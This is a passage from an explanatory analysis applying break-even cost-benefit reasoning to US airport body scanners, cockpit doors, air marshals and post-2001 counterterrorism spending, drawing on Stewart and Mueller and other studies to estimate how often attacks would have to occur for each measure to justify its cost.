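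TSA maintains that scanners do not lengthen the wait, because X-raying bags is the slowest step. It counted a delay only for the roughly 1% of passengers who refuse the scan and have a pat-down instead. They lose 150 seconds each, at a total cost of $2.6 million a year. An Australian trial found that the scanners were slightly slower than standard screening and that the average passenger was six times more likely to set off an alarm. At $40 an hour, a ten-second delay per boarding would cost about $80 million a year, or 40% of TSA's total.

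*How to Think About the Tiny Cancer Risk Posed by Airport Scanners* (Dorf, 2010) applies break-even reasoning to early scanners that used X-rays, counting lives instead of money. Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, estimated that the radiation would cause about 16 fatal cancers for every billion passengers scanned. With two billion air passengers a year worldwide, that would be 320 deaths in a decade. He concluded that the scans would seem justified if they stopped even one otherwise successful attack per decade, since a jumbo jet can carry that many people. By his estimate, they would have to stop about three attacks per decade on planes with 110 people aboard. TSA removed its X-ray scanners by May 2013 because they could not run new privacy software, and the remaining machines do not use ionizing radiation, so this risk no longer applies at American airports.

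The software replaced the image of each passenger's body with a generic outline, which reduced the loss of privacy, but passengers still have to submit to a scan or a pat-down. TSA said that it could not put a money value on the loss of privacy and that no commenter had suggested a method. Break-even analysis can show how much the loss matters. If every boarding involved a scan, a loss of privacy worth 28 cents per boarding would double TSA's cost. Some passengers would pay nothing to avoid the scanner, and others would pay much more than 28 cents.

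### Travellers who drive instead

Flying is much safer than driving, so a security measure that leads people to drive instead can cause deaths. The usual evidence for this is a 2007 study by the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, which linked the airport security introduced after September 2001 to a 6% fall in passengers on all flights and a 9% fall on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Stewart and Mueller cite the study for an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year, but leave these deaths out of their calculation.

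At $9.1 million each, 500 deaths a year would cost $4.6 billion, 22 times TSA's figure for the scanners. No plausible attack rate would justify that. But the study predates the scanners, and as TSA pointed out, the study's results concern much larger changes, such as the federal takeover of passenger screening and the screening of all checked baggage. The 500 is also an estimate. Nobody can identify the drivers who would otherwise have flown, so researchers have to infer extra miles driven from a fall in air travel, and then deaths from those miles. An error at any step affects the result.

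Harper and colleagues first attribute the 500 deaths to post-2001 security in general, but by the end of their comments they argue that as many as 500 people a year may die because of the policies that the scanner rule would ratify. The study cannot support the second claim. They say that scans and pat-downs irritate passengers more than other measures do, which may be true, but they do not estimate how many people stopped flying because of them.

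TSA answered that it had seen no credible evidence that scanners affect the demand for flights. This isn't very reassuring either, because even a small effect would matter. At $9.1 million per death, 22 or 23 extra road deaths a year would double the cost of the scanners. If a 6% fall in flying causes 500 deaths, a fall of less than 0.3% would cause 23. Passenger numbers change by more than that from year to year for many reasons, so TSA could easily have missed such a fall, and any resulting deaths would be nearly as hard to observe as the attacks that the scanners might prevent.

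The Competitive Enterprise Institute made road deaths the centre of its case when it challenged the final rule in 2016. Its *CEI Final Reply Brief* (2016) argued that TSA had never estimated how many passengers would drive instead, and so could not know whether the scanners saved more lives than the extra driving took. The D.C. Circuit denied the challenge in a short unpublished memorandum, *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017). The court found that TSA had responded sufficiently to the objections and deferred to the agency's judgment, according to Law360's summary, *Competitive Enterprise Inst., et al v. DHS, et al*. The following year, the D.C. Circuit (2018) also upheld TSA's refusal to reopen the rule, so TSA never had to estimate the number of extra drivers.

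## What does the test say about other aviation measures and about counterterrorism spending as a whole?

Body scanners are meant to detect bombs, while several other measures on American flights exist mainly to prevent a repeat of the September 2001 hijackings. The costs of these other measures vary enormously, and break-even analysis gives a clearer result for most of them than for the scanners.

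### Keeping hijackers out of the cockpit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to fit hardened cockpit doors by 2003. A secondary barrier protects the cockpit when the crew open that door in flight. The Federal Flight Deck Officer programme lets pilots volunteer to carry guns in the cockpit. Federal air marshals are armed officers who travel among the passengers, usually in first class, where they can see the cockpit door.

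In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost $800,000 per life saved and air marshals $180 million. Regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million. According to the inputs quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), the doors cost $40 million a year and remove 16.67% of the risk, while the marshals cost $900 million a year and remove 1.67%.

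Together, these figures imply that about 300 people a year would die without security, equivalent to one attack on the scale of September 2001 every decade. This attack rate is a guess, but it can be converted into a break-even rate. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, the doors would be worth their cost even if such an attack came only once in 125 years, while the marshals would be worth theirs only if there were almost two a year.

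In their 2013 paper, Stewart and Mueller used break-even analysis and counted economic damage as well as deaths. They put the loss from one hijacked airliner flown into a building at $50 billion. The low end of their range, $10 billion, comes from the attack on the Pentagon. The high end, $100 billion, is half of their upper estimate for the September 2001 attacks, because two of the four planes did most of the damage. As before, they assumed that the other layers of security, including the hardened doors, stop 93% of hijackings.

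| Measure | Cost a year | Share of all attempts it stops | Break-even point in attempts | Break-even point in otherwise successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | one every 200 years | one every 2,800 years |
| Hardened doors | $40 million | 20% | one every 250 years | one every 940 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | one every 50 years | one every 570 years |
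| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year | one every 4 years |

The baseline trap applies to Stewart and Mueller's break-even points for barriers, armed pilots and marshals, which are rates of attempts. The last column is calculated from their inputs. They give no break-even point for the doors, so the row for doors combines the 2008 cost with the 2013 model, in which the doors stop 75% of the hijackers who reach them. The fourth column rounds the marshals' share of attempts up to 1% from the model's 0.66%. Without the rounding, their break-even point would rise to 3.6 attempts a year.

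The marshals cost 89 times as much as the barriers and stop a much smaller share of attacks. In Stewart and Mueller's model, a barrier on every plane would stop 75% of the hijackers who got that far. A marshal on board would stop nearly every hijacking, but only 10% of hijacked flights would have one. By outside estimates, marshals are on less than 5% of all flights. Their $1.2 billion cost includes $250 million for the seats that airlines have to give them. A marshal costs about $3,300 per flight and an armed pilot about $15.

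Air marshals fail the test even under generous assumptions. If the loss from an attack and the marshals' effectiveness were both twice as high, breaking even would still require 0.6 attempts a year, or one attack every 17 years that would have succeeded without the marshals.

Stewart and Mueller also tested a package that would put barriers on every plane, double the budget for armed pilots and cut the marshals by three quarters. It would cost $357.5 million a year and stop 5.8% of all attempts. Keeping the marshals at full strength would stop 5.9% and cost an extra $900 million a year. At a loss of $50 billion, that extra spending would pay for itself only if there were at least 18 attempts a year. This is the best argument against the marshals, because it compares them with a cheaper way of doing the same job.

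A defender of the marshals could reply that they deter more attacks than the model allows, because hijackers never know which flights have a marshal on board. Stewart and Mueller accept that marshals may deter some hijackers and that the service can move them quickly to meet a new threat, but add that passengers who expect a marshal to fight back might hesitate to do so themselves. To break even, the marshals have to avert one $50 billion attack every 42 years, by deterrence or force. Nobody can show that they don't, but barriers and armed pilots would presumably deter many of the same hijackers for 3% of the price.

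Schneier on Security's *Consumer Reports on Aviation Security and the TSA* quotes a critic who calls the doors' protection an illusion and wants double doors, and it mentions 51 incidents since April 2002 in which crews reported problems with the doors. The doors are so cheap that this matters little. Even if they stopped only 10% of the hijackers who reached them, they would break even with one otherwise successful attack every 125 years.

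A bigger worry is that a hardened door also protects anyone inside the cockpit. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. At $10 million a life, one such crash on an American airline every 37 years would double the yearly cost of the doors. To break even, the doors would then have to avert one $50 billion hijacking every 625 years instead of every 1,250, so they would probably still be worth the money.

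In 2023 the FAA adopted a rule that requires secondary barriers on newly built airliners for American passenger carriers, but not on planes already in service. If an airliner lasts 20 years, as Stewart and Mueller assume, only about a quarter of the fleet would have barriers five years after the requirement took effect, and hijackers could choose a plane without one. The 2013 calculation supports fitting barriers to the whole fleet.

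### Missiles, bombs and airport terminals

None of these measures would stop a missile fired from the ground. Stewart and Mueller cite von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan's 2006 paper on whether to protect airliners against such missiles as an example of the growing use of break-even analysis in homeland security. For the loss from a successful attack, they cite a RAND study, which estimated that shooting down one airliner could cost the economy more than $15 billion. RAND assumed that the government would close American airspace for a week and that air travel would fall by 15% for six months.

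At that loss, a missile defence would have to avert one attack every 15 years for each $1 billion a year it cost. If the analyst counted only the plane and the people on board, as TSA did for the scanners, the loss of a Boeing 737-700 would be $1.1 billion, and the defence would have to avert one attack every 13 months. So the case for missile defences depends mostly on how the government and passengers would react to an attack. A plan to reopen the airspace within a day or two might prevent much of the loss at far lower cost.

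Air marshals are even less cost-effective against bombs than against hijackers. In their 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller attribute only a tenth of the marshals' budget to stopping bombs, assume 0.15 bombing attempts a year and put the loss from a successful one at $25 billion. Each dollar spent then yields two cents of benefit. By the same estimates, marshals would break even at six attempts a year, checkpoint screening at about one a year, and the FBI and police at one every four or five years.

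Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, studied ten ways to protect the public areas of a large airport, using costs that RAND had compiled for Los Angeles. One was to add check-in staff and screening lanes, which would shorten the queues that a bomber might target. This would cost $5 million a year and reduce the risk from several kinds of bomb by about 45%. If an attack did $1 billion of harm, the measure would break even at one attack on the airport every 90 years.

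But 20 attacks on airports in the United States and Europe between 1998 and 2011 killed 64 people, or about three per attack. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of roughly $30 million per attack, so the extra staff would have to face an attack about every three years to break even. Stewart and Mueller conclude that attacks would have to be much more likely than they are now to justify the extra protection. They criticise the RAND study, among others, for assuming that an attack on the airport was certain, which makes almost any measure look worthwhile.

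### The added $75 billion

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, apply the same formula to the increase in US domestic counterterrorism spending after September 2001. By their count, annual spending rose from about $25 billion to about $100 billion, in 2010 dollars. The $75 billion increase consists of $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. This figure excludes nearly $50 billion a year in indirect costs, such as time spent in airport queues.

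Their baseline is a country with no counterterrorism measures. They assume that the older measures and a more alert public would stop 45% of attacks and that the added spending stops another 50%, leaving 5% to succeed. They call these assumptions generous to the added spending, because governments usually take the cheapest and most effective precautions first. The added spending would break even if attacks would cause $150 billion in losses a year without any security.

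| Kind of attack | Loss from one | Break-even rate without any security | Averted by the added money | Would still succeed in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year | 180 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year | 18 |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 a year | 0.375 a year | 0.45 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 a year | 0.075 a year | 0.09 |
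| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 a year | 0.015 a year | 0.02 |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large, because it would have to avert an "implausibly high number" of attacks. The number they emphasise depends heavily on the assumed loss per attack. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), published a few months after the earlier article, they calculate that the added money breaks even only at 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square, or more than four a day. That calculation uses a risk reduction of 45% and implies a loss of $100 million per attack, while the earlier article's table puts a Times Square bomb at $500 million. The lower loss accounts for most of the difference between "four a day" and "one a day".

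The last column of the table, which is not in their article, applies their 5% to the 12 years after September 2001 to find how many attacks would have succeeded if the country had been exactly at its break-even point. For attacks the size of the Boston bombing, that number is 180. Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States in those years. Those terrorists killed 19 people, and only one attack, the Boston bombing itself, was about that size. The added spending can't have paid for itself by stopping attacks like Boston or London unless security stops far more than 95% of them.

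The record is much weaker evidence about attacks on the scale of September 2001. At the break-even point, security would have let through an average of 0.45 of them in 12 years, so there would have been a 64% chance of seeing none. The plots are better evidence. At the break-even point, terrorists would have carried out about nine such attacks in 12 years without any security to deter or stop them, and security would have had to avert eight or nine.

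Mueller and Stewart found nothing like that. Some plotters hoped to destroy airports or bring down the Brooklyn Bridge, but these plans seem to have been well beyond their abilities. The closest case is probably the 2006 London-based plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Eight more such plots would be hard to miss, unless security deterred most of the plotters before they began.

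### Nuclear bombs

Each row of the table weighs all the added money against one kind of attack, but the benefits of preventing different kinds add up. Suppose that without any security, the country would suffer ten Boston-size attacks and one London-size attack a year, an attack on the scale of September 2001 every ten years and a nuclear bomb at Grand Central every hundred years. The expected loss would be $80 billion a year, a little over half of the $150 billion needed for the added money to break even. The nuclear bomb accounts for $50 billion of that loss, although it is by far the least likely of the four. If it came every 40 years instead, the total would exceed $150 billion.

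So whether the $75 billion is justified depends largely on the chance of a nuclear attack, and the record since 2001 provides almost no evidence about that chance. Mueller considers the chance that terrorists could get and use a nuclear weapon vanishingly small. He and Stewart cite an opposing view from Graham Allison, a political scientist who wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that a nuclear attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. An even chance over ten years means about 0.07 attacks a year. If an attack caused a $5 trillion loss, the expected loss would be nearly $350 billion a year, and the added spending would pay for itself by reducing that by 22%. If an attack on a port caused a $1 trillion loss, even a perfect defence would not be worth $75 billion.

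The decade covered by Allison's forecast passed without an attack. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because by his own odds the chance of no attack was nearly even.

Mueller and Stewart's better reply is that most of the money goes to the wrong things. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, they argue that someone who fears a nuclear attack should pay for international agreements to track nuclear material and for stings against smugglers, rather than spend tens of billions of dollars a year on protection that would do little against an atomic bomb. They note in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that the vast majority of homeland security spending is aimed at small attacks by amateurs.

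If they are right, the 50% risk reduction should not be used in the nuclear rows. If the added money removed only 2% of the risk of a bomb at Grand Central, it would need 0.75 such attacks a year to break even, instead of 0.03. To defend the budget by pointing to nuclear terrorism, an official would have to show which parts of the budget make a nuclear attack less likely, and by how much.

### Counting the wars

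The $200 billion loss for September 2001 includes deaths, damage, lost travel and a fall in output. It leaves out the costs of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which Mueller and Stewart call "extended costs". They cite a 2013 estimate of more than $4 trillion for both. If every attack on that scale led to wars as expensive as these, each one would cause a loss of about $4.2 trillion, and the added spending would break even at one such attack every 28 years instead of three every four years.

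Mueller and Stewart give several reasons for leaving the wars out. Few attacks provoke such a reaction. After 2001 the United States both increased its security spending and went to war, so the spending was not a substitute for war. They also argue that the wars' damage was self-inflicted, and that avoiding an overreaction is the cheapest counterterrorism measure. They point out that Canada did not send troops abroad after the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight killed 280 of its citizens, although the loss was almost as large, relative to population, as that of September 2001.

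Their advice about overreaction is sensible, but it doesn't determine which costs to count in the loss. If a government can predict that it would respond to a large attack with a war, then a measure that averts the attack also averts the war, whoever is to blame for it. The analyst should multiply the cost of the war by the chance that the attack would cause it, and add the result to the loss. Even a 10% chance of a $4 trillion war would add $400 billion and cut the break-even rate from 0.75 attacks a year to 0.25. The chance that the next large attack would lead to a war is a political judgement, and it affects the result more than most of the other figures in the calculation.

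### The last dollar

The break-even result for $75 billion of spending is an average, so it doesn't show which parts to cut or whether the last billion did any good. Suppose the first $10 billion stopped 40% of attacks and the other $65 billion stopped only another 10%. For attacks the size of September 2001, the first part would break even at one attack every eight years, while the rest would need more than three a year. The overall break-even rate of 0.75 a year would hide how much better value the first part was.

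Mueller and Stewart put the FBI's counterterrorism budget at $3 billion a year. If that spending removes 90% of the risk, they calculate that it would break even at about seven Boston-size attacks a year, or one attack on the scale of September 2001 every 60 years. They accept that some readers might find this plausible enough to justify the money. Their other results for the same budget are less favorable. At a 50% risk reduction, the spending would break even at one attack on the scale of September 2001 every 33 years.

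If all security together stops 95% of attacks and the FBI accounts for 90 points of that, the other $97 billion a year adds five points. That spending would break even only if almost ten attacks on the scale of September 2001 were attempted every year. Dividing the credit differently could make the FBI look like poor value and the rest look better. Break-even analysis can't determine how to divide the credit among measures that work together, so the analyst has to remove one measure at a time and estimate how many more attacks would succeed without it.

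Applying the test to each increase in spending usually shows that extra security adds less and less value. Stewart and Mueller's 2018 paper estimates that copying Israeli aviation security, with interviews for all passengers and marshals on every flight, would cost the United States another $90 billion a year and raise the share of bombing attempts that fail from 93.1% to 96.6%. Judged only by the bombings it would stop, at $25 billion each, the change would need about 100 attempts a year to break even. Some of the first $10 billion spent on aviation security could still be very good value.

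Mueller and Stewart say their result does not mean that every measure is unjustified, and that marginal increases in spending are harder to judge than the total.

### How much risk aversion would justify the spending?

All of these break-even points assume a risk-neutral government, while a cautious one might pay more than the expected loss. Mueller and Stewart, following OMB guidance, reject risk aversion in public spending on safety. A national government can absorb a loss that would bankrupt a household, such as a fire. They also argue that money spent on small risks could save more lives elsewhere, citing an expert group's estimate that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives.

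People dread terrorism more than ordinary accidents, and a study for DHS suggested valuing deaths from terrorism at twice the usual figure. Doing so would greatly raise the estimated loss from a shooting, where deaths and injuries make up almost the whole loss, but would barely change the estimate for the largest attacks. Deaths account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from the September 2001 attacks, so doubling their value would lower the break-even rate from 0.75 to about 0.68 attacks a year.

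In the 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller also allow for modest risk aversion by accepting a measure that costs up to three times its expected benefit. They base this allowance on the practice of British safety regulators, who require a precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk and sometimes accept a factor as high as ten. Spending on the FBI and police returns 69 cents of benefit per dollar against bombs, so it passes Stewart and Mueller's test only because of this allowance. Checkpoint screening returns 15 cents per dollar and still fails.

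Justifying the marshals would take much more risk aversion. According to the 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller had earlier calculated that a very risk-averse official would be 48% likely to keep the marshals even if the chance of an attack were as low as 1% a year. They think few, if any, other agencies are that risk-averse. On the 2013 figures, the marshals' expected benefit at one attempt every hundred years is $5 million a year, so the official would be paying $240 for each dollar of expected loss averted. If the 1% refers to otherwise successful attacks, the price falls to $24, which is still more than twice the highest British factor.

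The marshals seem easier to justify if the threat is greater. With a factor of ten, they would pass the test at one otherwise successful hijacking every 42 years, and with a factor of three, at one every 12 or 13 years. A cautious official who expected hijackings at these rates could reasonably keep the marshals if there were no cheaper alternative. But barriers and armed pilots do much the same job, so risk aversion is a reason to fund those first.

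With a factor of ten, the $75 billion would also break even if there would be one attack on the scale of September 2001 every 13 years without any security, which is no longer absurd. But if the attacks were the size of Boston's, it would still take 30 a year. The same caution would also justify spending far more on floods, epidemics and road accidents, and few governments apply it evenly. Mueller and Stewart attribute much of the caution about terrorism to "probability neglect", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for focusing on how bad an outcome would be without regard to how unlikely it is.

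Politicians also have their own reasons to keep spending. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who says that nobody can prove a politician wrong for supporting more security, while anyone who cuts it will be blamed for the next attack. They reply that governments have relaxed some rules without much protest. TSA let passengers carry short scissors again in 2005, and its PreCheck programme lets travellers it considers low-risk keep their shoes and jackets on. Britain, Canada and Australia spend less than half as much on homeland security, relative to their size, and their politicians don't seem to suffer for it.

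Break-even analysis also works for dropping a measure, such as the rule that ordinary passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints, which DHS ended in July 2025. Suppose the rule had taken half a minute on each of 363 million boardings a year, which leaves out travellers with PreCheck and is half the total that Harper and colleagues used. At their value of $40 an hour, the lost time was worth about $120 million a year, so the rule would have broken even if it averted one $25 billion bombing every 200 years.

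At a rate of 0.15 bombing attempts a year, as in Stewart and Mueller's 2018 paper, the shoe rule would have had to stop about 3.2% of all attempts on its own to break even. That is almost as much as the 3.5% they credit to the entire checkpoint, with its scanners, X-ray machines and 30,000 staff.

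## How likely would an attack be without the measure?

A break-even point is of little use until someone compares it with a plausible attack rate. Analysts have to estimate that rate from past attacks, statistical or commercial models, or expert opinion.

### Past attacks

The Cato Institute counts 208 attackers who killed 3,577 people on American soil from 1975 to 2025 for political, religious or similar reasons. The attacks of September 2001 killed 2,979 of them and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168. All the other attacks killed 430, or about eight a year over the 51 years. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths come to $700 million a year with the two largest attacks and $84 million a year without them.

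The number of attacks is harder to pin down because researchers count different things. *August News*, a newsletter from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, gives 235 terrorist plots in the United States in 2024 and 332 in 2025, with 10 and 42 deaths respectively. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a dataset of 750 attacks and plots between January 1994 and July 2025, or about 24 a year. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) describes a wider set of 2,976 successful, failed and foiled attacks in three years, including premeditated hate crimes and violence at schools and workplaces. Of these, 781 caused casualties, according to START's *June News*.

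The rise from 2024 to 2025 may be the start of a trend, but one year is little evidence of one. The Cato Institute found no statistically significant increase in the frequency of fatal attacks since 1975.

An analyst who takes a rate from one of these lists has to pair it with the loss from the same kind of attack. For example, the extra $75 billion a year in counterterrorism spending breaks even if there would be 300 Boston-size attacks a year without security. START found 332 plots in 2025, but that count doesn't show that the spending breaks even, because the losses were much smaller. The deaths in 2025 were valued at only about $420 million in total. Even if security stopped 95% of the harm, the deaths without it would have been valued at about $8.4 billion, against the $150 billion a year needed to break even. Injuries and economic damage would have to add more than $140 billion to close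 the gap.

Another difficulty is that all these attacks happened with security already in place. Airports added precautions layer by layer, often after an attack or attempt had exposed a weakness (Fortune, 2026). This matters little for a proposed measure, because existing security is the baseline and the recent record shows roughly how many attacks get past it.

For a measure already in use, the analyst can try to work backwards from the observed attack rate to the rate without the measure. Suppose a country suffers one attack every 20 years with the measure in place. If the measure stops half of all otherwise successful attacks, there would be two every 20 years without it, so it averts one. If it stops 90%, there would be ten, so it averts nine. The second estimate is nine times as large only because the analyst assumed a more effective measure. An analyst who already believes the measure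 works well will therefore infer a large benefit from the same record.

### What 25 years without a bombing can show

Working backwards fails when there have been no attacks, since dividing zero by anything gives zero. But a run of years without an attack still puts an upper limit on the rate. If attacks come independently at a steady rate r, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996). So if the rate were above 3/T, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in T years. Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper limit. The true rate may be far below it, or even zero.

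No bomb has destroyed an airliner that took off from an American airport in the 25 years since September 2001, so the upper limit is 3/25, or 12% a year. The scanners' break-even rate of about 5% a year is well below that limit.

The limit is actually higher, because the scanners have been in wide use since 2010. If they stop 87.5% of otherwise successful attacks, as in Stewart and Mueller's model, a year with scanners provides only as much evidence about the rate without them as an eighth of a year without scanners. The nine years before 2010 and the 16 years since therefore provide about as much evidence as 11 years without scanners, which raises the limit to 27%. On the same assumptions, ruling out the break-even rate would take more than 350 further years without a bombing.

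Attempts are much better evidence than successful bombings. At the scanners' break-even point of about 0.6 attempts a year, the expected number of attempts in 25 years is 15, and the chance of seeing none is about three in ten million. The chance of seeing no *successful* bombing in that time is 56%. One reason for the difference is that about nine in ten attempts fail even without scanners, so there are many more attempts to count than successes. The other is that an attempt foiled by a scanner still counts as an attempt, so the analyst doesn't need to know how well scanners work, except at deterring attempts.

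There have been very few attempted attacks at American airports since 2001. The shoe bomber boarded in Paris and Abdulmutallab in Amsterdam, according to Graphic News's list of bombings and plots. Officials found the two cargo bombs of 2010 in England and Dubai, according to FlightGlobal. TSA's history also lists the 2015 bombing of a Russian airliner that had left Egypt, which killed 224 people. In 2023, officers did find explosive material in a checked bag at an airport in Pennsylvania, but body scanners do not check luggage.

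A few attempts would not change the conclusion. The upper limit rises from 3/25 a year with no attempts in 25 years to 4.74/25 with one and 9.15/25 with four. The count is four if the analyst includes the shoe bomber, the liquid explosives plot and the underwear devices of 2009 and 2012, which were all plots by passengers against American airliners that began abroad. The last column below uses Stewart and Mueller's estimate that 9.8% of attempts would succeed without scanners.

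| Attempts in 25 years | Upper limit on attempts a year | Upper limit on otherwise successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 3.6% |
| *Scanners break even at* | *about 0.6* | *about 5%* |

A rate of 0.6 a year would be consistent with the record only if there had been at least nine attempts. This is a stronger argument against the scanners than the absence of successful bombings, but one weakness is that it depends on the assumed loss. If a bombing did $50 billion of harm, the top of Stewart and Mueller's range, the scanners would break even at 2.7% a year, and four attempts would no longer rule that out.

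The break-even rate also depends on the assumption that 9.8% of attempts would succeed without scanners. If half would succeed, 0.11 attempts a year would justify the scanners, and even a record of zero attempts would not rule out that rate. *Commercial Airline Bombing History* lists 88 cases since 1933, of which 56 (64%) caused deaths. That share is not comparable to the 9.8%, because the list includes suicides and insurance frauds, and airports had far less security for most of the period. Plots that the police broke up early are also less likely to be listed.

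A count of attempts also misses any plots that stay secret. Some officials claim that the government has foiled many more plots than it has disclosed. Mueller and Stewart find it hard to believe that police agencies, which readily publicise their successes, would keep only the big ones secret. Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, asked these officials for examples, even in general terms, and received none.

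The count may also miss attempts that prosecutors charged as lesser crimes. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, and the rest lead to lesser charges such as immigration violations. Mueller and Stewart reply that nobody who served a short sentence on such charges appears among the 54 Islamist cases they found. Either these people were never terrorists or they gave up very easily. Even if the 54 cases were only a quarter of the total, there would have been about 18 a year, still far fewer than the 300 Boston-size attacks a year needed to justify the $75 billion.

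### Attacks on the scale of September 2001

There have been too few attempts at the largest attacks to estimate their likelihood by counting. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, use smaller attacks. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, left out the World Trade Center attack, and used the pattern of the rest to calculate the probability of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York.

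Among attacks that kill at least ten people, one that is ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. This pattern is called a power law. It has a heavy tail, meaning that huge events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Clauset and Woodard estimate that any given deadly attack has about a one in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of attacks that deadly is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 30%.

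Other curves fit the data about as well as a power law. Clauset and Woodard tried several and refitted each to 10,000 random resamples of the data to allow for chance variation. The last column converts their central estimates to an average interval.

| Model of the largest attacks | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% | 113 years |
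| Power law with estimated starting point | 35% | 18–67% | 94 years |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 193 years |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 337 years |

The models disagree because they have to extrapolate beyond the data. The deadliest attack left in the data, the truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people, less than a fifth of the number killed in New York. Clauset and Woodard conclude only that September 2001 was not a statistical outlier. All four models support that, since none gives a probability close to zero. But for break-even analysis, the difference between one attack in 94 years and one in 337 could easily decide whether a measure is worth its cost.

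These figures also cover the whole world, while an American measure protects mostly Americans. For economically developed countries alone, Clauset and Woodard put the chance over the 40 years at 23%, with an interval from 4% to 50%. That interval is equivalent to a range from one attack every 58 years to one every 1,060.

Even an estimate this wide can settle some questions. On Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, older measures and a more alert public would stop 45% of attacks on this scale, and the extra $75 billion breaks even if there would be 0.75 such attacks a year without security. If the threat had always been that high, at least 55% of the attacks before 2001 should have succeeded, or about 14 between 1968 and 2001. There was one in the whole world. The extra spending could break even only if the threat has grown enormously since then. Clauset and Woodard get a similar estimate using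 only attacks from before September 2001, and they see no dramatic change in the worldwide probability over the decades they studied.

Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021, which depend heavily on how common terrorism is in general. With 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, the chance of one on the scale of September 2001 was 4–12%. With 2,000 a year, the 2007 level, it was 19–46%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. No attack that large occurred in that decade, which is unsurprising under the first two scenarios. For 2025, the Global Terrorism Index, as summarised by Human Progress, gives 2,944 incidents and 5,582 deaths, which is closest to the middle scenario. But only 1% of the deaths were outside countries affected by conflict, according to ReliefWeb, so a fall in attacks in the Sahel would lower the worldwide forecast without making New York much safer.

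Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their data include only attacks that happened, so their probabilities already reflect whatever governments did to prevent others. They also assume that the process producing attacks stays the same over time. A published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), questions whether history alone can predict rare events involving people. For example, no American president had been killed in office by 1864, so a forecaster relying on the record would have expected none to be killed in the next 40 years, but three were.

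That forecaster mistakenly treated a record of zero killings as a rate of zero. The 3/T rule, applied to the 75 years since 1789, gives an upper limit of 4% a year, or 1.6 killings in 40 years. Three killings would still have been more than expected, but not astonishing. According to the response, terrorist attacks also tend to cluster, so a quiet period is weaker evidence than the rule implies.

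### An insurer's model

Insurers need estimates for every kind of attack, including kinds that have never happened. LaTourrette and Willis took their estimates from a model that Risk Management Solutions had developed for insurers. The company also sponsored their research centre at RAND. The model starts with the probability of any terrorist attack in the United States in the coming year, then divides it among cities, 35 types of target and 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a five-kiloton nuclear weapon. Ten cities account for 89% of the probability. Attacks that need more skill, money or time get a lower probability. For each combination of city, target and attack, the model estimates the deaths, injuries and damage.

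The land-border rule that LaTourrette and Willis studied was estimated to cost between $260 million and $520 million a year, depending on whether children were exempt, which documents border officers accepted and how much cross-border travel grew. The estimate includes what travellers pay for documents, the value of trips they no longer make, and the government's equipment and staff. The 7% to 13% risk reduction needed to break even applies to the version the border agency preferred, which was estimated to cost $360 million a year.

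That range covers only different ways of valuing deaths and injuries. LaTourrette and Willis also halved and doubled the risk, and tried a method that counts only medical costs and lost work. The yearly loss then ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the required risk reduction from 35% down to 3.5%. An official might believe that a document check reduces risk by 3.5% but find 35% absurd.

The model's central estimate is 450 deaths a year among people at work alone. The Cato Institute's average for 1975 to 2025 is 70 deaths a year among all people, including those killed in September 2001. If the model's losses were reduced in the same proportion, the border rule would have to prevent roughly 45% to 85% of all terrorism losses to break even. Since the rule adds to existing security, the historical average is a reasonable baseline, and against it the rule looks like very poor value.

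This shows that the estimate depends largely on attacks nobody has seen, and so on the people who judged how likely those attacks are. The model could still be right, because its average includes nuclear and biological attacks that might kill tens of thousands of people once in several centuries, and most 50-year periods would then have far fewer deaths than the average.

### Expert judgement

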